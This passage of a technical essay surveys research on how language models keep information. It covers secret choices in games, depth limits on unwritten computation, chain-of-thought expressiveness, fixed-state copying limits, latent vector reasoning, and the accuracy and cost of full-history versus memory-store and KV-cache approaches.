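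A correct answer doesn't show that the model was storing four numbers from the start. DeepSeek-R1 could have made them up after the final question and then worked through all the instructions, which were still in the conversation. A model that recognised the trick could skip the steps and name any number twice. The poor scores without written reasoning are also ambiguous, because the task requires the model to carry out many operations as well as remember the numbers.

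### Secrets that drift

A model that worked out its secret from the opening of the conversation would have to get the same result each time as the conversation grew. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They gave a model ten numbers or ten named things, told it to choose one secretly, and had another model guess with yes-or-no questions. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so the question never appeared in the main game.

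GPT-4o named a different item from the turn before in 43% of turns when the items were numbers and 23% when they were named things. Most of the models changed their item at least once in every conversation. Luo and colleagues set the hosts to choose the most probable token wherever the provider allowed it, so random sampling can't explain GPT-4o's changes. Its choice depended on what the other player had asked in the meantime.

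Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that asking which item the model chose adds text and so produces new activations. The answer shows which item the model favours after reading the question, and it may not have represented that item before. If the model hadn't already chosen an item, it had no belief that could drift.

Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly. Their later answers were spread over all ten. When the text instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. When he let the software sample a choice and added it to the conversation, the model's later preference matched that choice in about 99% of cases. Both models could keep to a secret once it was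 in the text, so their difficulty was in forming one silently.

Training can make the named item more stable. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its answers in the number game close to the first one it gave, and the share of turns on which its answer changed fell from 37% to 14%. About 95% of conversations still contained at least one change. The result comes from one model on a simple task, but it suggests that models fail to form a stable secret partly because of how they are trained.

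### Words a model represents before writing them

Although models can fail to keep a Hangman word, their activations can represent a planned word that influences the text before it appears. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the activations represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before the model had begun the second line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

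This is good evidence that activations can contain something unspoken that affects later output. It doesn't conflict with the theorem once one allows for words that the text and weights determine, because the first line and the weights produced the plan. But the plan only had to last one line. A Hangman host has to keep the same secret word through several exchanges, while each new guess gives it a reason to think of other words.

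Some choices seem to form much later. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) examined models that had read two conflicting documents and could base their answer on either. A *probe*, a simple calculation trained to read one property from the activations, identified which document a Qwen model would use, scoring 0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still identified the document the model used when the order of the documents changed. But it worked this well only on activations from the point where the model was forming its answer. Probes at the end of the prompt or the start of the response were much weaker.

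A probe that finds a model's answer just before the word appears may be weak evidence that the model has decided on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that the activations at that point must contain whatever the model needs to produce the word, whether or not it has decided on an answer. To separate the two, the paper looks at places where a model's chain of thought is about to mention a candidate that won't be its final answer. A probe that only detects the next word will pick that candidate, while a probe that detects the decision should pick the final answer. In Hangman, a probe therefore has to find the secret at the start of the game, well before the model reveals it.

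### An experiment that could settle the question

Existing tests measure either what models say later or choices that last about a sentence. A better test would combine the branching conversations of Baldelli and colleagues with a change to the activations, like the label swap that placed Alice in Bangkok.

1. The experimenter starts several hundred games with differently worded openings. The model replies with the length of its word and writes no reasoning. The software always chooses the most probable token.
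2. In separate branches, the experimenter asks for the word, asks about individual letters and offers other words that fit. Only games where all the answers agree on one word go on to the next step. If hardly any do, this model isn't holding a secret that it can use.
3. For the remaining games, a probe tries to predict the word from the activations at the end of the opening reply. The experimenter tests it on words and openings that it wasn't trained on.
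4. In a game where the word is "quaint", the experimenter replaces the part of those activations that represents "quaint" with the corresponding part from a "planet" game. The text stays the same, and the rest of the game runs without interference. A random change of the same size serves as a control.

Only that part of the opening's cache can be replaced. Replacing the whole cache would in effect give the model a different opening, which would change the word even if the model worked it out afresh each time.

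If the model returns to "quaint" after the swap, it is probably recalculating its secret from the text on every turn. If its answers become inconsistent after the swap but not after the random change, the activations affect the secret but don't store it in a form that this swap can replace. If the model now places an E in fifth position, denies that the word is "quaint" and reveals "planet", it is reading a stored choice from its activations. In that case, "planet" would appear nowhere earlier in the conversation, and deleting the cache and rebuilding it from the text would change the secret back to "quaint".

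## How much can a model compute without writing anything down?

A hangman host has to store one word and keep it unchanged. Other tasks require a model to repeatedly update what it has stored, with each update depending on the one before. In a shell game, for example, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and swaps pairs of cups, and the player has to say where the ball ends up. A model can perform only a limited number of these updates in its activations, because it has a fixed number of layers.

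### Following a ball through the layers

Suppose there are three cups, the ball starts under cup 1, and the text lists four swaps:

| Cups swapped | Ball afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | under cup 2 |
| 2 and 3 | under cup 3 |
| 1 and 2 | under cup 3 |
| 1 and 3 | under cup 1 |

The obvious method fills in the table one row at a time, using each row to work out the next. In a transformer, a layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. If layer 1 computes where the ball is after the first swap, layer 2 can handle the second swap. At one swap per layer, a model with 80 layers can track 80 swaps.

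The KV cache doesn't remove this limit, because attention in layer 5 can read only the cache's layer-5 entries, which the model computed from the output of layer 4. No later position can read a result that first appears in the last layer's output. To get that result back to layer 1, the software has to turn it into a token and add it to the text. Each written token lets the calculation pass through all the layers again.

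A model can handle more than one swap per layer. Two swaps in a row equal one rearrangement of the cups, which the model can work out without knowing where the ball is. One layer could combine the swaps in pairs, the next could combine those results in pairs, and so on, so 100 swaps would take 7 rounds. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that models trained on rearrangements learn methods like this. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in ordinary language models reading about objects that people add, remove and move. The models gathered the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating the situation sentence by sentence.

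Combining the swaps in pairs still takes more rounds as the list grows. With three or four cups, cleverer methods can handle any number of swaps in a fixed number of layers. Nobody knows such a method for five or more cups, and most theorists expect that none exists.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) measured the limit with a harder task related to the cup game. An object has 60 possible orientations, each token specifies a rotation, and the model must name the final orientation. The researchers trained small transformers to do this without writing anything down, giving them the correct orientation at every position during training.

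| Layers | Rotations the model could follow |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Models that wrote down the orientation after each rotation were right every time on lists of up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced this written record with filler tokens, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60. Filler gives the model more positions to compute on, but it processes them in parallel within the same few layers.

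Some of their other results seem to reflect poor learning more than a limit on depth. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of four-rotation problems with its full chain of thought, but no Qwen3 model exceeded 3% without one. A network with dozens of layers has enough depth for four rotations. The models also failed on versions of the puzzle that a fixed number of layers can solve at any length. In practice, then, a model may need to write things down even for problems well within its theoretical limits.

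### How much writing adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve if it may write tokens before answering. The number of tokens can grow with the input length, n.

| Tokens written first | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, which probably excludes the game with five cups |
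| About log n | At most slightly more, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where it helps |
| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, including the game with any fixed number of cups |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

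The negative results are qualified with "probably" because they depend on unproven conjectures. Most specialists believe that circuits of fixed depth can't solve the five-cup game, but nobody has proved it.

The positive results have conditions too. The model has a fixed number of layers, but it must be able to attend to the whole input and everything it has written, so its context window has to grow with the problem. The numbers inside it must also become more precise as the text gets longer, by a constant number of bits for each doubling of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention that splits equally among the positions it selects, and a slightly modified way of rescaling vectors between layers. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

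In their construction, the written text serves as the memory. Each token records one step of a simulated computer, including what it wrote and which way it moved along its row of memory cells. To read a cell, the model uses attention to retrieve the latest token that wrote there. This requires exact matching, but attention that averages over the text gives cell numbers only as fractions. Cell 12 would appear as 12/40 at the 40th token and as 12/55 at the 55th. Merrill and Sabharwal get rid of the denominator by scaling a four-part vector to length one:

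φ(x) = (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) / length

Here x is the cell and i is the position in the text. The result depends only on x, and the product of two such vectors is 1 only if they represent the same cell. A transformer can therefore use its own text as addressable memory, without a database, as long as all the text stays within its context.

### Simulating any computer

A real context window has a fixed size. If the model always picks the most probable token and the system stores nothing outside the window, the system can be in only a finite number of states. It must eventually stop or repeat itself, so it can't run every possible program.

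Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an external memory removes this restriction. He used a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer that follows a table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape. The machine he chose has only 15 states and two symbols, but it is *universal*, meaning it can run any program that any computer can run.

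In Schuurmans's system, a table outside the model stores the tape, the current position on it and the prompt for the current state. At each step, a program inserts the symbol at the current position into the prompt, and the model replies with a few short assignments. For instance, in state A with a 0 on the tape, the correct reply leaves the 0 in place, moves one cell to the right and switches to state B. The program stores these changes and fetches the next prompt. Schuurmans limited the program to simple text matching and counting so that it wouldn't do the main computation itself.

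Every step this machine takes is one of 29 cases. Schuurmans tested all of them on Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and every reply was correct. If each step is right, any sequence of steps is right too, so the system can run any program as long as the external memory is large enough.

A year later, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did without the separate table. Their model reads the first two symbols in a long line, adds its output to the end, and moves forward by one symbol, so it eventually reads its own output. They proved that such a system can simulate any Turing machine, and that 2,027 rules are enough for a universal one. With a single fixed prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

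This disproves the claim that a language model needs a database or similar separate store to be a universal computer, but it doesn't show that activations are enough. Until its next turn, a symbol is outside the model's window and is stored only in the software's copy of the text. This text is a readable record outside the network, with no limit on its length.

Working without addresses is also very slow. With 1,000 symbols in the line, simulating one move to the left on the tape takes about 2,000 calls to the model. One move to the right takes on the order of a billion, because the number of calls grows with the cube of the line's length. With Schuurmans's external table, either move takes one call. So universality doesn't require an addressable store, but having one greatly reduces the number of calls.

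Neither proof establishes much about how reliable a model is on ordinary work. Both rely on checking every case on a short list, with a prompt designed for those cases and no randomness in the output. A user's request doesn't come with such a list. Schuurmans describes the behaviour he relied on as brittle. Some models failed, and he couldn't get Flan-U-PaLM to handle "if, then, else" instructions consistently, so he rewrote them all as "if, then". If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time, so storage for a million steps is of little use unless something catches the mistakes.

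### What a fixed-size state can hold

The cup game takes many steps but very little storage, since the model only has to track one cup. Copying a text takes little calculation, but the model has to store all of it. Some networks, such as linear attention and the small network in *Titans*, read text into a state of fixed size, which puts a simple limit on how much they can copy.

Suppose the state has b bits. It can then take at most 2ᵇ different values. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ different strings of n tokens. Once the network has read a string, everything it writes depends on its state and its fixed weights. If two strings lead to the same state, the network produces the same copy for both, and at least one copy is wrong. To reproduce every string of length n, it needs a different state for each:

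Vⁿ ≤ 2ᵇ, so n ≤ b / log₂ V

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, give the example of a state with 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The state holds 32,000 bits and each token takes 15.6 bits, so a network with this state can copy every possible string only up to a length of 2,050 tokens. At 2,051 tokens, no such network could correctly copy more than about 1 in 42,000 of the possible strings.

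This limit applies to arbitrary strings. Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so a good network could fit more of it into the same space. The same arithmetic applies to external records, so a notes file with a fixed maximum size can't preserve every conversation either. The important difference is whether the memory can grow. A KV cache grows with the text, and Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in the transformer's size.

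Their experiments show that fixed-state models fail well before this limit. The researchers compared transformers with Mamba, a family of fixed-state models. When trained from scratch to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba models did. They also gave pretrained models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

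In copying tests with the trained models, the large Mamba models had enough bits to store the text, so the capacity limit can't explain why they did worse. They hadn't learned to use the space well. In another test, they did much better when they saw the search phrase before the text instead of after it, because they could then ignore everything that didn't match.

Jelassi and colleagues also note that networks with a running state can be better than transformers at tracking a value that keeps changing, as in the cup game. They recommend combining the two designs, as some current models such as Qwen3.6-27B do. The copying limit applies to that model's fixed-state layers but not to the model as a whole, because its full-attention layers have a growing cache.

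### Reasoning in vectors

Written tokens get a calculation back to the first layer, but they are a narrow channel. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, while the vector it came from consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a method from 2024, skips the token and feeds the final vector straight back into the model as its next input. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), with x for the question and e for the vectors fed back:

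h_t = F(x, e₁, …, e_t), e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

F is the transformer, h_t is its last vector, and g either leaves that vector unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. The model repeats this a set number of times, then answers in words. Researchers train it on written reasoning, replacing the steps with vectors a few at a time. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that such a vector doesn't have to represent a single word, so in principle it can represent several possible next steps at once.

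Coconut can therefore get around the depth limit without writing text. He and colleagues show that any fixed number of these vector steps has the same limit as a single pass, so the number of steps still has to grow with the problem.

The vectors may not preserve what the model needs. In *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?*, Farhan and Chaudhary (2026) argue that each pass overwrites facts from earlier ones, and report that 87% of the information is gone by the sixth pass. They calculated this figure from the cosine between the vectors after the first and sixth passes, which averaged 0.126 over 100 examples with GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

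A low cosine means that two vectors point in different directions, not that information was lost. If a network rotated every vector by 90 degrees, the cosine would be 0, but rotating them back would recover everything. A vector that records where the ball is should also change when the ball moves. In the formula above, the earlier vectors e₁ to e_t remain in the input, where attention can still read them. The 87% therefore measures how much the vector changed, and the amount of information lost is unknown.

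The remedy that Farhan and Chaudhary propose may be useful all the same. They add a second vector c, which lasts through all the passes, and three learned gates that control what the model reads from it (r), what it drops from the current vector (f) and what it writes (w):

h′_t = (1 − f) ⊙ h_t + r ⊙ c_{t−1}

c_t = norm(c_{t−1} + w ⊙ h′_t)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and h′_t replaces h_t as the next input. In one example, where the answer was William Penn, plain Coconut answered Henry David Thoreau and the version with the extra memory got it right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests:

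| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | Planning puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 16.5 | 4.0 | 76.7 |
| Written reasoning | 40.6 | 11.0 | 55.0 |
| Coconut | 31.4 | 10.4 | 92.0 |
| Coconut with the extra memory | 34.0 | 14.0 | 96.0 |

The extra memory helped on all three, though written reasoning was still best for mathematics. The HotpotQA score dropped to 8.8 when the researchers blocked all writing to c, but was 13.2 when they blocked it only after the second pass, so most of the benefit seems to come from saving early results. These results come from single training runs of one small model, and gains of two to four points could shrink in a repeat.

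Other work from 2026 also casts doubt on whether models make good use of such vectors. In *SCOPE* (2026), a 135-million-weight model passed intermediate results along as vectors, and beyond two steps it could read them back only 1 to 6% of the time. According to *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), earlier studies found that removing Coconut's vectors often made little difference to accuracy. If so, the model was getting its answers mostly from the question and its weights. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes cases in which later steps overturned a correct result, so more passes can even do harm.

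### Tests that would settle the point

A proof that fixed-depth circuits can't solve the five-cup game would settle the theoretical question for a single pass. It would be a major mathematical result, and nobody expects one soon.

Researchers could more easily test whether the extra steps have to be written down. They could train several versions of the same network on the five-cup game, each with one extra step per swap. One version would write the ball's position as a token, another would feed back a vector, and a third would get only filler. A fourth would overwrite a single entry in an external table while the software deleted all earlier text. The training games would have up to 50 swaps and the test games several thousand. If the vector version kept up with the one that writes, the model would need repeated passes but no text. If it fell behind as the games got longer, researchers would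 need to find out whether the vectors had lost the ball's position or the model had failed to read it. They could use a probe to look for the position in all the stored vectors, and swap one early vector between two games to see whether the answer depends on that vector.

The fourth version would show whether an external store can replace the written history. It probably can for the cup game, since the model only has to remember one entry. Random strings would be a harder test because the store has to grow with the text. If a model with a fixed window and an external table copied strings much longer than its window, but failed on the same strings once the researchers removed the table and every other copy of the text, the table would be necessary in the strictest sense.

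## Accuracy and cost: full history, written notes and saved activations

Most assistants never reach limits like these. A user's whole history often fits in the context window, so the developer can choose whether to send the full history with every question, send a few written notes, or load saved activations. These options differ in how much information they preserve and how much they cost.

### Finding a fact in a long history

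The full history contains everything the user said, but models don't use all parts of a long text equally well. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that they often did worse when the relevant passage was in the middle. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) also cites later research in which models could use much less text than their advertised windows allowed, and extra text made their reasoning worse.

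Newer models still have this problem, to very different degrees. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's tests, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 92.9% of questions about conversations of roughly 16,000 tokens and 82.4% of questions about conversations of roughly 101,600 tokens. On the same conversations, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 48.2%. The questions also differed between the two tests, so length may not be the only cause.

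*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. With the whole history in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered 66.6% of the 500 questions about a user's past chats in LongMemEval. In a separate run on 306 questions that draw on more than one chat session, the model received only the sessions that contained the evidence and got 88% right. Removing the irrelevant sessions seems to have raised accuracy by about 20 points, even though questions that combine several sessions should be harder. The kind of dilution that left the drawer with 3% of an attention head's weight could explain the lower score with the full history, but we can't tell from this test whether it did.

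In one of the 36 remaining failures, the user had mentioned a 5-gallon fish tank, talked at length about a new 20-gallon one, and mentioned only once, in a question about plants, a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. Asked how many tanks the user had, "including the one I set up for my friend's kid", the model answered two. It left out the 1-gallon tank, although the question mentioned that tank and all the relevant sessions were in the model's context.

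Fan and colleagues call this *state drift*, meaning that the right information is in the context but the model uses an outdated or incomplete version of it. Two judge models agreed on this label for 16 of the 36 failures, though human annotators tended to apply it less often. Letting the model reason before answering gave no clear benefit. On 50 questions, the model scored 84% without reasoning and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

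These comparisons use only small or inexpensive models. The most capable models of 2026 may lose less accuracy over a long history, in which case full history would compare more favorably than it does here.

### Full history against extracted facts

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared full history with a store they built with Mem0's open-source software. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, read each conversation in segments and extracted facts. For each question, the software retrieved 20 facts and GPT-5-mini answered from them. GPT-5-mini also graded every answer three times, and the majority vote set the final grade.

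| Test | Average history | Store, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 15,966 tokens | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 22,997 tokens | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |
| LongMemEval | 101,601 tokens | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |

With the same model answering, full history beat the store by 35 points on LoCoMo and 33 on LongMemEval, which test factual recall. It led by only 7 on PersonaMem v2, which tests whether answers fit a user's preferences and habits. These are lasting facts that an extraction model is likely to write down. The store slightly outscored GPT-OSS-120B on two tests, but a different model gave the answers, so this is weak evidence about memory.

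On LongMemEval, extraction reduced an average history of 101,601 tokens to 2,909, or about 35 to 1. The paper's bill for embeddings covers 1.842 million tokens for 500 histories, which suggests the extracted text averaged nearer 3,700 tokens. The answering model saw even less, because the search returned an average of 1,046 tokens per question, about 1% of the history. A detail can be lost when the extraction model leaves it out or when the search misses it, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

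Three of the store's mistakes came from the extraction step. One user had visited two museum exhibitions a week apart, but the store had recorded only an interest in art-themed day trips, and the model said the visits were 0 days apart. Another had been a marketing specialist at a startup, but the store recorded that the user had managed interns there, and the model gave that as the previous job. A third had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the store still listed two. With the full history, GPT-5-mini answered all three questions correctly.

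These results apply to one design with a cheap extraction model. A better extractor might have recorded the museum dates, and a system that kept the transcript, as MemGPT does, could have searched for them. The test also filled the store before the first question, whereas a real assistant has to update its store as the conversation continues.

### The tenth question

A store is cheaper only if the user asks enough questions, because the developer has to pay for extraction first. The full-history method also relies on saved activations to be affordable. With *prompt caching*, the provider saves the KV cache for text it has recently processed and, in these tests, charges 90% less for those tokens when another request begins with the same text.

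For N questions about one history, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculate the two costs as:

full history = F + (N − 1) × c

store = W + N × r

F is the cost of the first question with the full history, and c is the cost of each later one at the discounted rate. W is the one-time cost of building the store, and r is the cost of each question answered from it. For a history of 101,601 tokens, their totals imply F = $0.0265, c = $0.00359, W = $0.0437 and r = $0.00132. The store is cheaper when:

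N > (W − F + c) / (c − r) = 0.0208 / 0.00227 ≈ 9.2

The store therefore becomes cheaper at the tenth question. After 20 questions it has cost $0.070, which is 26% less than the $0.095 for the full history.

A longer history barely changes the break-even point. At 500,000 tokens, the store becomes cheaper at the ninth question instead of the tenth. W, F and c all grow roughly in proportion to the history, so most of the growth cancels out in the fraction. At these prices, no history length would bring the break-even point below nine questions.

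The discount matters much more than the length. Without it, every question would cost $0.0265 with the full history, and the store would be cheaper from the second question on. The provider doesn't keep the cache forever, so someone who asks a dozen questions in an afternoon will usually get the discount, but someone who asks one a week may not.

These calculations also treat wrong answers as worth as much as right ones. If the LongMemEval accuracy figures hold, each correct answer over 20 questions costs 0.57 cents with the full history and 0.71 cents with the store, and the store becomes cheaper per correct answer only after about 37 questions. Even this comparison makes the store look better than it is if wrong answers do harm, for instance by giving an outdated dose of a medicine.

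Users may care more about speed than about fractions of a cent. Chhikara and colleagues reported that Mem0 cut the 95th-percentile response time on LoCoMo, which only one response in twenty exceeds, by 91% compared with full history.

### Why other tests find smaller gaps

In *ZenBrain*, Bering (2026) reports a much smaller gap on the same 500 questions. ZenBrain, a memory system from Bering's company, Zensation AI, scored 47.7%, against 52.2% for full history. The answering model read 963 tokens per question instead of 105,669, about 1/110 as many. That ratio leaves out the processing needed to build the memory from the same history. Bering tested a simplified scoring component, not the seven-layer system that the paper describes.

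Setting this beside the other LongMemEval results suggests why the gap is small:

| Answering model | Full history | Mem0 | Test by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.4% | 49.0% | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6% | 59.4% | Fan and colleagues |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 55.0% | 56.6% | Fan and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 47.2% | Bering |

Mem0's scores range from 47 to 59%, while full-history scores range from 52 to 82%. The gap seems to depend mostly on how well the answering model can use a long text. GPT-4o-mini loses little accuracy by switching to a store because it did badly with the full history, and Qwen-3.5-9B did slightly better with the store. A developer whose model reads long texts well could lose more accuracy by switching. Four results from three research groups are too few to establish this firmly, particularly since the groups ran Mem0 differently.

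In Bering's test, Mem0 stored passages unchanged, with no language model extracting facts, and returned five per question. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit had GPT-5-nano extract facts and retrieved 20. The three groups also used different models to grade the answers. Even full history, which has no store to design, scored 92.9% on LoCoMo in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test but 59 to 61% in Fan and colleagues'.

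Faults in a test's software can affect the results more than a memory system's design does. Bering's October 2026 paper corrects an earlier version after an audit. In the earlier tests, Letta (the successor to MemGPT) received no stored memories for 59 of the 500 questions because Bering's connecting software failed. The software also failed to clear Mem0's store between questions, so 89.8% of the facts retrieved for Mem0 came from other questions' histories. After Bering repaired both faults, Letta scored 48.4%, ZenBrain 47.7% and Mem0 47.2%. These scores are too close to rank the systems.

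Similar faults may affect other published comparisons. Two of the products that Fan and colleagues tested, LightMem and MemoryOS, scored between 6 and 8% on LongMemEval, where a model with no memory scored about 6%. The products may be that bad, but a faulty connection would give the same result. A company testing its own product has more reason to look for such faults in its own setup than in a competitor's, so its ranking is weak evidence even if it reports every score honestly.

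### Facts that change

LongMemEval and LoCoMo mainly test whether a system can find something the user said. Fan and colleagues designed a memory system, StateMem, for cases where later events have made some of what the user said untrue.

Suppose the store contains "User lives in Lyon" and "User flies from Lyon airport". When StateMem's language model extracts the second entry, it adds a link showing that this entry depends on the first. When the user announces her move to Oslo, the model marks the old home as superseded and adds the new one. An ordinary program then follows the link and flags the airport entry as possibly out of date. When she asks about a flight, the answering model receives all the current entries, the flag and the reason for it, with instructions to re-derive anything the change affects.

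To test this, Fan and colleagues generated 234 conversations with 322 questions. A program first produced a series of events, such as a rule and a later exception to it, and computed the correct answer. A language model then turned the events into dialogue. Most of the scenarios are designed so that a simple shortcut, such as trusting the latest mention or the most frequent value, gives the wrong answer.

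| Memory | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Mem0 | 17.7% | 14.9% |
| Embedding search | 20.5% | 13.0% |
| StateMem | 36.3% | 23.3% |

The conversations had only about 3,000 to 15,000 tokens, so their length can't explain why full history did so badly. In 64% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the specific wrong answer the trap was meant to produce. StateMem reduced this to 49%.

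Fan and colleagues call StateMem's lead an upper bound, because its rules match the shortcuts that define the traps. StateMem's links contributed less than the airport example suggests. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, marking superseded entries raised the score from 17.4% to 29.8%, but the complete system scored slightly higher, at 37.3%, when the program that follows the links was switched off. On the ordinary tests with the same model, StateMem roughly matched full history, scoring 65.6% against 66.6% on LongMemEval and 59.2% against 58.7% on LoCoMo.

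Another of their experiments weakens the case for building a store in advance. On 60 of the scenarios, they gave the models the whole conversation, plus what one of six retrieval or memory systems found. Before answering, the model had to write up to 250 words on how each relevant value had changed, in order, and then apply fixed rules, such as letting later values replace earlier ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68 to 75%, depending on the system, and Qwen-3.5-9B scored 57 to 62%. Qwen-3.5-9B scored only 28% on the same scenarios with the StateMem store.

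Some of the gain came just from writing notes. When the models wrote general notes of the same length, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 43 to 57% and Qwen-3.5-9B 25 to 35%. But the notes had to be about the question. 250-word summaries that a model wrote without seeing the question led to worse answers than no summary.

The 14.9% score for full history was therefore far below what the models could achieve with the same text. Fan and colleagues had switched off reasoning in the main test, so the models had to answer immediately. Written notes helped a great deal, but for conversations this short, the model could write them when the question arrived and discard them afterwards, so it needed to keep only the transcript.

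### What a summary leaves in the cache

When a model reads a text and writes notes on it, it also computes activations, which may preserve details that the notes leave out. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MEMENTO* with models that summarise their own reasoning as they work.

Their method, Memento, works as follows:

1. The model writes a block of reasoning. In the training data, an average block has about 1,150 tokens.
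2. It writes a short summary of the block, called a memento, while attention can still reach the whole block. The average memento has about 194 tokens.
3. The software deletes the block's keys and values from the KV cache but keeps those of the memento.
4. The model starts the next block, and attention can now reach only the original problem, the mementos and the new block.

To make training examples, Kontonis and colleagues took existing chains of thought and had a language model score each gap between sentences as a place to divide the text. An algorithm used the scores to split the text into blocks of fairly even length, and a language model then wrote a summary of each block, called a memento. A judge model returned mementos for correction if they lacked a formula or an intermediate value. Only 28% of the first drafts passed, but 92% did after two rounds of corrections. The researchers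 first trained models on this format with all the text available, and then with finished blocks hidden.

For most models, the method reduced the cache's peak size to between a third and a half of its original size. On AIME 2026, a competition-level mathematics test, Qwen3-32B scored 72.6%, down from 75.2%. About a point of that loss came from training on another model's reasoning, since a version trained on the same material without mementos scored 74.1%. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 66.8% to 57.3%, and further training with rewards for correct answers raised its score to 64.9%. On a busy server, the smaller cache let one graphics chip produce 1.75 times as many tokens per second.

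The model computes a memento's keys and values while it can still attend to the block, so they may carry details that the written summary omits. To test whether the model uses these details, Kontonis and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 in two setups. In both, the model wrote each memento while it could still attend to the block, but in the second, the software then discarded the entire cache and recomputed it from the problem and the mementos alone. Accuracy was 66.1% in the first setup and 50.8% in the second.

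The test set has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each one 64 times in the normal condition but only eight times in the other. Chance variation over 240 attempts is about 3 points, so the 15-point drop is unlikely to be luck. A more serious objection is that the model had trained only with mementos whose keys and values were computed with the full block in view, so part of the drop may come from its lack of training on recomputed ones rather than from lost information. A model trained with recomputed caches might do better with the same words.

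In their blog post *Memento*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues describe a second test that avoids this objection. They put a random five-digit passcode into one block of reasoning and then hid the block. Later mementos didn't contain the passcode and never attended directly to the block, but linear probes could still recover the passcode from their keys and values well above chance. The information must have passed through the activations of earlier mementos. It weakened with distance but was still detectable seven blocks later. The probes show that the passcode was present, but not that the model could have used it.

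These results fit the rule that the tokens determine the cache, because the extra information came from the text of the deleted reasoning. Saved activations can therefore preserve more information than a summary, but not more than a complete transcript.

### Making the cache smaller

Instead of writing a summary, a developer can save the cache for a document and compress it. The simplest methods delete the entries that seem least useful. *SGD-KV* (2026), for example, identifies the attention heads that are best at combining information from different parts of a text and reserves more space for them. It reports that this cut the cache by up to 75% on contexts of up to a million tokens without reducing accuracy.

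Deleting entries works less well when the cache has to shrink much further, because no small selection of the original entries preserves enough of a long text. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) describes an intermediate method that computes a smaller set of entries so that attention behaves much as it did with the full cache.

*Cartridges* (2025) goes further and trains a small cache for each document. The cache, called a cartridge, begins as a set of adjustable keys and values, and the model's own weights stay fixed. The software divides the document into chunks and has the model write questions and answers about each one. It then runs the model twice over each exchange, once with the chunk in context and once with only the cartridge C, and adjusts C to bring the two sets of predictions closer together:

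minimise Σ KL( p(next token | chunk, exchange so far) ‖ p(next token | C, exchange so far) )

KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. The sum covers every token of every practice exchange. Training the cartridge to predict the document's own text worked much worse.

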